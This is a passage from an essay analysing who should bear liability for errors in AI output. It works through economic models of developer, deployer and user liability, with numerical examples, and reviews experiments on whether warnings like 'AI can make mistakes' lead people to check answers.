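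Grossman argued that the same pressure applies to a monopolist whose customers will never return. In his simplest example, a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and he can't lie about the number but may leave it out. If he does, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Similarly, Grossman reasons that a buyer offered less than a full warranty should conclude that the seller is hiding poor quality. By this logic, a disclaimer is a sign of a poor product, and a deployer with a good product would avoid issuing one.

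A deployer might even prefer to be liable. Daughety and Reinganum show that sellers can prefer liability when customers can't see how much care they take. In the example, a deployer that checks and promises full compensation pays $40 per answer ($20 for the check and $20 in claims) and can charge $80 more than for an unchecked answer, so it gains $40 before legal costs. Since 0.4% of its answers would still be wrong, legal costs would erase that gain only if they reached $10,000 per wrong answer.

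AI companies mostly don't behave this way. None of the six consumer services that Pandit and colleagues examined gave any assurance of accuracy. This is probably because Grossman's conditions don't hold, though all six could be poor products. He assumes that both sides can easily establish afterwards whether the product failed, but it can take a lawyer to settle whether a tax answer was wrong or the question was unclear. In his main model, the customer can't affect the chance of failure, whereas a chatbot user can make a wrong answer more likely by leaving out a crucial fact. He also assumes that customers draw conclusions from the terms, but *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* cites evidence that consumers rarely read and compare warranties before they buy. One fault in a widely used model can also produce thousands of claims at once, which might worry even a careful company.

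Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't offer more warranties. He noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms.

The promises that AI developers do make, such as Anthropic's on intellectual property, fit his conditions better. Both sides can observe a copyright claim, and the exception for customers who should have known about the infringement deals with careless use.

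Voluntary promises have another weakness, according to Daughety and Reinganum. Once the seller has taken care, a customer can offer to give up her right to compensation in return for a lower price. Both gain because the deal saves the cost of possible lawsuits. But a seller that expects customers to make this offer has less reason to take care.

### What full liability can get wrong

A customer who expects full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, use this to explain why warranties usually cover only part of the loss. The buyer can't observe the quality the maker built in, and the maker can't observe how the buyer uses the product. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, describe the best warranty as balancing the two sides' incentives.

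The same balance can exist for AI output. Suppose half the errors that the deployer's check misses depend on facts only the recipient knows, such as how many people she employs. She could catch these errors by checking the answer herself, which would cost her $5 and prevent $10 of harm. She will do so only if she bears more than half of the loss, so the deployer's share must be below 50%. The deployer checks only if its share is above 25%. Both therefore check when the deployer's share is between 25% and 50%, whereas a complete disclaimer stops the deployer from checking and full deployer liability stops the recipient.

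Recipients also know what they will do with an answer. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot different questions, but only a hundred will act on the answer, and the deployer can't tell which. Checking every answer would cost the deployer $20,000 and prevent $8,000 of harm, so even a fully liable deployer would skip the checks and pay an expected $10,000 in total claims. Recipients wouldn't check either, because they would be sure of compensation. With a disclaimer, the hundred who plan to act would each spend $60 on a check and together suffer $2,000 of harm, for a total of $8,000 instead of $10,000.

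This is a good argument for a disclaimer, as long as recipients know the true error rate. If they think it is 0.5%, they won't check, and the harm is $10,000, the same as under full liability, except that the recipients bear it.

Daughety and Reinganum describe proposals by some legal scholars to have sellers quote two prices, one with liability and one without, and let customers choose. A deployer could offer unchecked answers at the customer's own risk, and checked ones for $20 more plus the expected cost of claims. If the customer can't check the answers herself, the $20 is worth paying when she has more than $1,250 at stake. This avoids charging people for protection they don't need, but a customer who underestimates the error rate will choose unchecked answers too often.

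Liability can also lead to too much checking. A deployer that pays for exactly the harm it causes has no reason to check too much, but it may do so if it also faces other costs, such as punitive damages or lost reputation. Suppose the check in the example cost $90, more than the $80 of harm it prevents. A fully liable deployer that would also lose $1,250 in reputation avoids an average loss of $100 by checking, so it checks when it shouldn't. Mistakes by courts can have a similar effect, and doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests that their patients don't need.

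Liability might also keep useful tools off the market, but higher prices alone don't show that it does. Shavell points out that if taxi companies had to pay for the pedestrians they injure, they would raise fares and carry fewer passengers. He counts this as an improvement, because the passengers who stop riding valued their rides at less than the full cost, including the accidents. Likewise, if a checked answer costs $40, including the harm that remains after checking, and the customer values it at $30, nothing is lost when the deployer stops offering it.

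Polinsky and Rogerson (1982) argue in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* that having no liability can be better than strict liability when sellers have enough market power. Such sellers already keep prices high and sell too little. Strict liability makes their products as safe as they should be, but sales remain too low. Without liability, customers who underestimate the danger buy more, and the extra sales can outweigh the loss of safety. The argument depends on customers being wrong about the risk, so it weakens as they learn how often AI fails.

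The case is more convincing for free tools. Suppose a chatbot's answer is worth $200 to the user but earns its provider only $5 in advertising. Full liability would cost the provider at least $40 per answer, so it would shut the service down, and the user would lose an answer worth far more than its expected harm. If the provider could charge her $40, it would have no reason to shut down.

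## Does checking depend on whether the AI's developer or its user is liable?

So far we have treated the AI's error rate as fixed. In practice the developer chooses how much to spend on reducing it, and that choice also depends on who pays for mistakes. A rule that makes the deployer check carefully may leave the developer with little reason to improve the AI.

When a developer's disclaimer works, the loss from a bad answer stays with the business that used the AI. This is roughly what economists call user liability, which they compare with developer liability. It isn't exactly the same because a third party may still be able to sue the developer, and the disclaimer then matters only if the user has agreed to reimburse the developer.

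### An architect who can check the AI

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm somebody else. One of their examples is an architect who can use a proven design or an innovative one. The events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the new design suits the site. Nobody can see the answer.
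2. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price for the AI. The architect sees the price but not the spending.
3. She knows how good such systems generally are, guesses the rest, and decides whether to buy.
4. The AI recommends for or against the new design. If it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so it is still right half the time.
5. She can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination. A check catches some hallucinations but not all.
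6. She picks a design. If the new one fails, the client suffers the damage.

The paper gives a numerical example whose figures can be read as thousands of dollars. The new design earns the architect an extra $4,000, but it fails on 30% of sites, which costs the client $20,000 and the architect $4,000 in lost reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

Suppose the architect is liable. Without useful advice, she expects to lose 30% × $24,000 = $7,200 by building the new design, against a gain of $4,000, so she sticks with the proven one. Suppose she then gets an AI that is right 80% of the time. About 32% of its favourable recommendations are hallucinations. A check catches 80% of those, and each one it catches saves her $3,200 on average ($7,200 − $4,000). The check is therefore worth about $830 to her, so she pays the $200 for it.

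If the AI is right 97.5% of the time, the same check is worth only $93, so the architect builds without checking. If it is right 55% of the time, she won't risk the new design even if a check finds no errors, so checking is pointless. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Because the architect bears the client's loss as well as her own, the best choice for her is also the best overall.

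Under developer liability, the AI's developer pays if the user follows a favourable recommendation and the design fails, but the user still pays if she builds against the AI's advice and it fails. Suppose she checks a favourable recommendation and finds that it was a hallucination. If the developer would still be liable, she would build anyway, because building would bring her $2,800 on average ($4,000 minus 30% × $4,000). If finding the hallucination would make her liable, she would have to give up a profitable job. She is better off not checking in either case, so she never does, however unreliable the AI is.

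This changes if she cares more about her reputation. If a failed design cost her $20,000 in lost work, she would check even with the developer paying, as long as the AI was right between about 55% and 92% of the time. If she were liable herself, that range would be about 63% to 98%. Developer liability therefore makes her stop checking too early, at 92% instead of 98%. It also makes her check between 55% and 63%, where she ought to use the proven design. If checks were less effective, she might avoid the AI altogether, because she would know that she would not check its advice and would fear for her reputation if it was wrong.

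### What the developer does with its share of the risk

Under user liability, the developer in this model spends nothing on accuracy. The architect would pay more for a better AI, but she can't tell whether she is getting one. The developer earns more by skipping the investment at any agreed price, and the architect knows this when she decides what to pay.

A liable developer has a reason to invest in accuracy. Each additional percentage point of accuracy prevents a failed design on 0.3% of projects, which saves the developer an average of $60 per project in compensation. With the costs in the paper's illustration, the developer would raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to about 86%.

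User liability therefore leads to better checking, while developer liability leads to a better AI. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be the better rule only if checking is worth its cost and the AI's starting accuracy is in the middle range. In the illustration, at a starting accuracy of 80%, the total gain per project after all losses and costs is $1,428 under user liability and $1,380 under developer liability. Above a starting accuracy of about 83%, developer liability is better, even though a check would still be worth its cost up to 95%. If AI keeps improving, a developer's disclaimer that was useful at first can become harmful.

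For some tasks, the developer's disclaimer leads to no extra checking and removes the developer's reason to invest in accuracy. If the new design failed on fewer than one site in six, the architect would build it even without an AI. She would then follow every favourable recommendation without checking, whoever was liable. She might check an unfavourable one, but in that case she would be liable under either rule.

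OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim accuracy in their terms but still work hard to reduce errors, contrary to the model's prediction that developers spend nothing. The model assumes a single developer that sells once, whereas real customers can leave and can read public test results. The paper also shows that if customers could see accuracy perfectly, making users liable would produce the right amount of both checking and investment in accuracy. Underinvestment is more plausible for narrow tasks, where accuracy is harder to see. An architect can look up how an AI scores on general benchmarks, but probably not how often it is right about flat roofs in wet climates.

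A more accurate AI can lead users to stop checking while checks are still useful. When the developer is liable and the architect has $20,000 of reputation at stake, she stops checking once the AI is right more than 92% of the time, although a check remains worth its cost until the AI is right 98% of the time. When she stops, the total gain falls by just under 2%, because the developer has to spend more on accuracy to make up for the lost checks.

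Second, better human checking can make the AI worse. If nobody checks, a liable developer saves $60 per project from another point of accuracy. If the architect catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer saves only $12, and if she catches 90%, only $6. Investing less in accuracy is partly sensible, since her checks already catch some of the errors. But the developer cuts back too far because it ignores what accuracy is worth to the architect, who also loses good projects when the AI wrongly advises against them.

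If the architect and the developer split the loss, she has some incentive to check and the developer has some incentive to invest. As her share grows, she checks better and the developer invests less. Anthropic's liability cap leaves a small customer with close to full liability, even though it looks like a split, because once one failure has used up the cap, a second in the same year would cost Anthropic nothing more.

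Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over output from its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can work as a commitment, because customers who can't observe how hard Microsoft tries to avoid infringement can see that it will pay if it fails.

### Making the developer liable only if the user checked

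De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule meant to motivate both parties. Under this rule, the user is liable if she didn't check the AI's recommendation, and the developer is liable if she did.

This rule gives the architect the strongest reason to check, because checking both catches errors and shifts the remaining risk to the developer. In the illustration, if a court can see what she found, she keeps checking until the AI is right about 96% of the time, compared with 95% under ordinary user liability. When the AI's accuracy is between 95% and 96%, checking costs more than the harm it prevents, and she does it only to protect herself from liability. The developer also has some reason to improve the AI, since it pays for the errors her checks miss. But once the AI is good enough that she stops checking, the developer is never liable and stops investing in improvements, so ordinary developer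 liability works better from that point.

The rule is hard for courts to apply because they have to establish that the architect checked and, unless she cares a great deal about her reputation, what she found. Otherwise she could check, discover that the recommendation was a hallucination, build anyway for an average gain of $2,800, and leave the developer to compensate the client. A court could learn from a log that she had the cited studies open for twenty minutes, but it could hardly tell from the log whether she realised they didn't support the design.

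The developer usually controls the log that records whether a user checked the AI's output. Chan (2026) argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that the best liability rule depends on what a court can see in the record, and that developers can design the record along with the recommendations. A developer that is liable only if the user checked the output would have a reason to build software that records checks poorly. The user would want a button that records a check after one click.

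Ordinary user liability can be better than both alternatives only where checking is efficient, the AI is moderately accurate, the user's reputation matters little to her and courts can't verify what she found. De Chiara and colleagues point out that these conditions may not be hard to meet, and that the cost of litigating over who checked what may be unreasonably high.

The standard terms of AI companies don't let customers who check outputs carefully pass the remaining losses back to the developer. This is true of Anthropic's terms for businesses that use Claude, though its promise on intellectual property comes closer to such a rule because it excludes careless customers.

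### Users who overrate the AI

The architect may not see the developer's spending, but she guesses the AI's accuracy correctly. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, drop that assumption. In their model, a developer chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge. The user then decides whether to buy it, receives a prediction and chooses how much effort to put into her own judgment. A wrong decision harms an outsider, and the law divides liability for that harm between the user and the developer.

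In a medical example, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the user is a doctor. Through effort, she can learn whether treatment would help the patient if he were ill, but not whether the prediction is correct. In the model, she treats whenever the AI reports illness, unless she has learned that treatment would be useless. Her effort still prevents harm because it stops some of the treatments that the AI wrongly recommends.

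Suppose treating a healthy patient does $10,000 of harm, half of patients would gain nothing from treatment even if they were ill, and the AI is right 90% of the time. For a fully liable doctor, finding out for certain whether treatment would help is worth 10% × 50% × $10,000 = $500. If she wrongly believes the AI is right 95% of the time, she values it at only $250, the same as if she judged the AI's accuracy correctly but was liable for only half the harm.

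If the doctor judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is the best possible rule. She puts in the right amount of effort because she is liable for all the harm. The developer also invests the right amount in accuracy, because she will pay more for an AI that reduces the claims against her, and the developer, as the only seller, can charge her the full value of each improvement. De Chiara and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about investment because in their model the buyer can't see improvements. Whether a developer's disclaimer discourages investment in accuracy therefore depends heavily on what customers can observe before they buy.

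If the doctor overrates the AI, she puts too little effort into checking, however the loss is split between her and the developer. The developer may invest too little or too much in accuracy, depending on how she perceives improvements. Suppose true accuracy rises from 90% to 92% while her estimate rises from 95% to 96%. She pays for only half of the improvement, so the developer invests too little. If her estimate rose from 91% to 94% instead, she would overpay and the developer would invest too much.

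Users probably underpay for improvements more often when the AI is already very accurate. If an AI is 90% accurate but a doctor thinks it is 95% accurate, her estimate can rise by only five points as its actual accuracy rises by ten, so on average she must undervalue the improvements.

Giving the developer a share of liability may help, but its direct effect is to reduce the doctor's effort, because she pays for less of the harm. Her effort can rise overall only if the developer responds by making the AI less accurate and she compensates strongly enough. Lower accuracy is welcome if the developer had been spending more on accuracy than it was worth, and the doctor may also take more care.

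If the AI's accuracy was too low to begin with, sharing liability between the developer and the doctor could raise or lower it. A liable developer wants fewer errors, but it also knows that the doctor checks less carefully as the AI improves, which increases the developer's own liability costs. The doctor puts in more effort only if accuracy falls further, so no split of liability improves both. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the gain in one exceeds the loss in the other.

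A developer's disclaimer is most harmful when users trust the AI too much, but removing it would not reliably restore their effort to check the AI's output. Correcting their beliefs about its accuracy would be more direct. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a monopolist has no reason to educate its customers about accuracy, although a company with competitors might want to correct what customers believe about its rivals' products.

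Another option is to hold the developer liable only if its AI falls below a minimum accuracy. A court would have to know what accuracy was worth achieving and how much the developer had invested, which is difficult with systems that even their creators struggle to explain. A minimum also wouldn't stop a developer from investing too much.

### Employees who check too little

The architect and the doctor decide for themselves, but in most organisations an employee uses the AI and the employer faces the claims. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She knows exactly how good the AI is and has no bias. Her employer sees the outcome but not how she worked. The model has no developer and no liability rule, but the employer's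 loss from failure can represent what the employer would owe a client.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to her and 26 to her employer. If she hands the task over unchecked, she loses 10% × 14 = 1.4 points on average. She will therefore hand it over unchecked whenever doing it herself would take more than 1.4 points of effort, unless she is good enough at checking to make checking worthwhile.

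This means a small difference in how hard employees find the task can cause a large difference in their failure rates. An employee who is poor at checking and finds the task slightly easier than the 1.4-point limit does everything herself, with a failure rate of 25%. Another poor checker who finds it slightly harder gives everything to the AI and checks nothing, with a failure rate of 35%. The two are almost equally well off, but the employer loses nearly a third of the value it got from the second employee before she had the AI.

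A small difference in checking ability can produce a similar jump. Suppose the task takes one point of effort for each of two employees. One has a checking ability of 0.35 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1 and does all the work herself. The other has a checking ability of 0.36, hands all the work to the AI and spends about three quarters of the maximum effort on checking. Their success rates are nearly the same, at 75% and 74% respectively. A manager who saw two similar employees working in completely different ways would therefore learn little about the quality of their work.

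A better AI can make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, some people who are bad at checking its output and used to do the task themselves find it worth delegating, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. If they delegated because they wrongly believed the AI had improved, their success rate would fall to 65%.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 cases from a chest X-ray dataset as an illustration rather than a test. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, which reduced the time per case by about a third. The AI alone matched them in 14. These results are consistent with a clinician who saves time and catches few of the AI's errors, but a difference of two cases is far too small to show that the AI made the readings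 worse.

For disclaimers, this means that making a company liable does not by itself make its staff check; the company has to pass some of its incentive on to them. One option in the paper is to pay employees for checking. A bonus that covers a fifth of the cost of checking makes more employees check and reduces the number whose work gets worse, but the employer has to observe the checking, as a court would have to under the conditional rule. A larger bonus for success also helps in some cases, though it can cost the employer more than it gains.

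A company's own disclaimer weakens its reason to do any of this. In the example, an employer with 26 points at stake is much worse off when the employee at the cliff's edge stops checking and forwards the AI's work. Under the paper's assumption that the employer bears 30% of her effort costs, it would prefer the unchecked work only if a disclaimer cut its stake, including its reputation, by about 84%, to below 4.2 points.

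### When the deployer disclaims too

The case for a developer's disclaimer depends on the user paying for the harm. But many deployers pass the same disclaimer on to their own clients, and none of the three models includes that chain of contracts. De Chiara and colleagues briefly consider what happens if nobody is liable. They conclude that this combines the worst of both rules, because the user checks as little as she would under developer liability and the developer invests as little as it would under user liability.

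The architect's case is worse. Under developer liability, she still avoids the new design when the AI advises against it, because she would have to pay for ignoring the advice. If nobody is liable, she gains $4,000 by building the new design and can lose at most $4,000 in reputation, so she builds it whatever the AI recommends.

| Who pays for the client's loss | How often the AI is right | What the architect does | Client's average loss per project, before compensation |
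|---|---|---|---|
| Architect (only the developer disclaims) | 80% | Checks every favourable recommendation | $240 |
| Developer | 86% | Follows favourable recommendations unchecked | $850 |
| Nobody (both disclaim) | 80% | Builds the new design regardless | $6,000 |

These figures come from one example, and the last row depends on her having only a modest concern for her reputation. With $20,000 of reputation at stake, she would follow the AI's unfavourable advice and check its favourable advice even if nobody could sue her. The order of the rows could also change, since a more accurate AI strengthens the case for developer liability. But the last row shows that a developer's disclaimer encourages checking only if the deployer keeps the risk it receives, so the first row doesn't justify disclaimers by everyone in the chain.

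*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that a deployer's checking falls to zero as its share of the harm approaches zero. This prediction is too strong for deployers with a reputation to protect, as the architect's example shows, but it is more convincing for harms that take years to appear or that nobody traces back to the deployer.

In all three models, the person harmed does nothing to prevent it. A real client could hire an engineer to review the design, but she would have little reason to if she assumed that the architect had checked it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another mismatch, inside the chain, where the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability rather than whoever designed the component that caused the error.

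The law blocks some disclaimers, so the table's last row is most realistic for purely financial losses, for business clients, and for people who don't sue because they believe the disclaimer.

A deployer can also escape the loss without a disclaimer if it can't pay. De Chiara and colleagues, like Obidzinski and Oytana, assume that everyone can cover the full harm. If a two-person firm could pay only $2,000 of a $20,000 claim, its incentive to check would be about as weak as if it had disclaimed the other $18,000. According to both papers, Hay and Spier (2005) found that it may then be best to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. AI developers' standard terms instead leave the smallest customers with nearly all of the risk.

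## Do warnings that AI makes mistakes lead readers to check?

A deployer's disclaimer does little harm if the recipient takes over the checking. In the earlier example, a check cost the recipient $60 and was worthwhile if she thought more than 1.5% of answers were wrong. A warning could help by raising her estimate above that level, provided she then acted on it. Most experiments so far suggest that a general warning changes little, though few measured checking itself.

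### Doubting, checking and relying

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use answers from AI. Their main interest was chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or citizens, like New York's. They distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source. It can fail, for example if a shopkeeper looks up the cash rule on an outdated page and misses the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

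A user can doubt an answer and still act on it, or reject it without finding an error. If a warning makes people more doubtful without making them check more, they will reject good answers along with bad ones.

Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but the reviewers classified only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. So when a warning fails to change people's decisions, it is usually unclear whether they ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects.

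### Experiments with a general warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two possible diagnoses, then received advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

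The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Given the margin of error, the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The students also gave the advice only about half as much weight as people in similar experiments usually do, so a warning had little room to reduce that weight further. And because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, students had no clear error to find.

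Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used the same warning with a text meant to mislead. Their first experiment had 603 American adults in six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written largely by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The warning had no detectable effect on readers' trust in AI-generated information or their agreement with the article's claims. A 174-word explanation of why AI text can mislead reduced trust, but readers who saw the explanation agreed with the article about as much as those who didn't.

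In a second experiment, with 620 people, one group read a short note after the article saying that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarising the main criticisms. This modestly reduced their agreement. These readers were responding to a check that somebody else had done. Neither experiment tested whether readers would check the article themselves, because participants went straight from the article to a word puzzle and then the questions. Trickle-down economics is also partly a matter of political opinion, which may be harder to shift than a belief about whether shops must take cash.

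In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) got a better result for disclaimers than the review's summary suggests. They asked 400 online participants to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in the jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

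In a study by Bo and colleagues, when wrong advice contradicted people's first answer to a logic question, those without the reminder followed the advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those with the reminder. The reminder didn't make people less likely to follow correct advice, which 71% followed with the reminder and 66% without it. Of the three interventions the study tested, only the reminder made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

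The reminder did not have that effect for the jars. The effect was also the only significant result among twelve overlapping comparisons of that kind, so it could be due to chance. Participants weren't supposed to consult outside sources, and the reminder added little to the time they spent on the advice. If the reminder worked, it did so by making people reconsider a puzzle they could solve by reasoning, whereas a shopkeeper would have to look up whether New York requires her to take cash.

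Training may not be enough to protect readers from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT output with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free output. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

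### What people say they do and what they do

When surveys ask people whether they check AI output, the answers sound reassuring. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. The researchers work at Google and at the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public-service advertising. They found that 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 669 (75%) said they check at least some of the time.

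The first figure shows that most readers already know AI makes mistakes, and this helps explain why general warnings do so little. But readers may still underestimate how often AI is wrong. Someone who believes that one answer in 200 is wrong could honestly agree that AI "sometimes" makes mistakes, and with that belief she wouldn't check the answer in the earlier example.

The second figure is weak evidence that anyone will check a particular answer. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say she checks some of the time. People also like to appear careful, and some may count rereading an answer as checking it.

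The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13% of those who answered the question volunteered that they "always" check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in the same month. Almost 95% reported verifying answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verify factual content. The surveys differed in their wording and participants, but such a wide range makes these self-reports a poor guide to behaviour.

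People often have sensible reasons for not checking AI output. Some told Kelley and colleagues that they only used AI for unimportant things, and others said that checking would take up the time they were trying to save. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious, which won't catch errors that look plausible.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they opened. Earlier researchers had mostly asked participants whether they used other sources. The participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer was already on the screen, and it was wrong for about half the questions. A button below it opened a Google search.

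Eighty-two people opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked, so checking seems to have been mostly a personal habit.

Even these figures probably overstate how much people check in everyday life. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, could earn ten pence for each correct answer and had a search button in front of them. The researchers also excluded some people who rushed through without effort.

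People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate either, but those who consulted another AI tool were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions with conflicting or confusing search results, so checking probably works better on ordinary questions.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of what this much checking is worth. If the 54 people in between checked half of their answers, recipients would check about 55% of answers overall. If each check costs $60 and catches 80% of errors, the checks and the remaining harm together cost about $89 per answer, compared with $100 if nobody checks and $40 if the deployer does. Relying on recipients is therefore only slightly better than no checking, even if each of their checks is as good as the deployer's.

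Yazan and colleagues didn't test a warning, which might have persuaded some of the 63 to look. Another logging study suggests that doubt alone may not be enough. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 77 people do quizzes, article summaries and travel plans with an AI that gave them planted misinformation. The people who relied most on the AI often pasted in whole paragraphs, and they accepted false claims even after hesitating over them.

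### Making checks cheaper or better aimed

A general warning can only increase the benefit readers expect from checking, and it does so equally for every answer. Other notices can make answers easier to check or show readers which ones to check.

Source links are the most common way to make AI answers easier to check. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping readers verify it. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers, while people who saw explanations relied more on both right and wrong answers.

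Suppose a link to the exact paragraph of the city's rules cuts the shopkeeper's cost of checking from $60 to $15. If she believes that only 0.5% of answers are wrong, she expects a check to save her $20, so she now checks even though her belief about the error rate is still wrong.

A link helps readers check an answer only if they open it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, one of whom said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush. The interviewees tended to prefer designs that show the relevant passage next to the answer, which makes checking easier.

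Confidence labels are less promising. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users an example of a chatbot's answer, some with sources or a confidence rating. These slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a label would have led them to check. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked and she didn't need to, so a label like that could even reduce checking.

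A deployer can also describe where its system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues tried this in 2023 with three kinds of AI-assisted task, and Blanchard and colleagues report that people who read the descriptions caught more errors. In later work on chatbots, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people judged an AI's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations matched the model's confidence. The evidence is still limited, but the economic case for giving readers this information is strong.

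Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 16 of those are among the 100 answers about recently changed rules. As before, a check costs $60 and each error causes $5,000 of harm.

| What recipients check | Cost of checking | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | $60,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Only the 100 about recent rules | $6,000 | $64,000 | $58,000 |
| Only the other 900 | $54,000 | $16,000 | −$38,000 |

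A reader who knows only that the average error rate is 2% would check everything or nothing, depending on how much she thinks a check is worth. If she also knows where the errors are, she can do nearly three times as much good with a tenth of the effort.

The notice has to direct readers to the mistakes, though. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting the words for which GPT-4o's uncertainty was highest. On the logic questions, this reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%. The share who followed good advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop could be due to chance. Uncertainty about the next word doesn't always mean uncertainty about the claim, so the highlights didn't reliably mark the mistakes.

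General warnings like "AI can make mistakes" are so common probably in part because a deployer can post them without checking any answers. To describe where its system fails, the deployer would have to test it, and retest it when the developer updates the model.

### When the same warning appears every time

Readers may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, a process psychologists call habituation. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers acknowledge that its effect may not last with long-term use. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, or varying how it appears in the conversation.

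Readers will probably get used to the warning. If 2% of answers are wrong, the same warning accompanies 49 correct answers for every wrong one. A reader who doesn't check also has few chances to learn that she should. There is a 36% chance that her first 50 answers are all correct, and if one is wrong, she may never find out. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. They were getting used to answers that seemed right, which could make a warning less effective even if they still noticed it.

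Kelley and colleagues also asked people to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. For "Verify the results", helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones four to one, but for "AI can make mistakes" the ratio was only 1.5 to one. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on how to check. But people don't necessarily act on a phrase they like, and some respondents complained that they didn't know how to double-check.

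Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of habituation in a study of 52 people, but it is doubtful that the study's ratings measured the influence of disclaimers. Participants read short texts about finance, medicine and AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For the texts about AI, a disclaimer in a banner at the top scored an average of 3.11, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people overlook such banners, but the average was 3.12 among people who saw no disclaimer. A convincing test of habituation would follow the same readers over weeks of ordinary use, which none of these researchers did.

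Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can backfire by making the AI seem honest. The evidence is very thin. It comes from written comments by some participants, one of whom felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The study recorded only ratings and comments, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked less. Spearing and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that ChatGPT's warning didn't significantly change trust. The idea is still plausible for some readers, because one person Warren and colleagues interviewed saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. If a warning did make such readers trust a chatbot more, they would probably check it less, since trust was the clearest predictor of not checking in Yazan and colleagues' logs.

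## Do people check more when they are held responsible?

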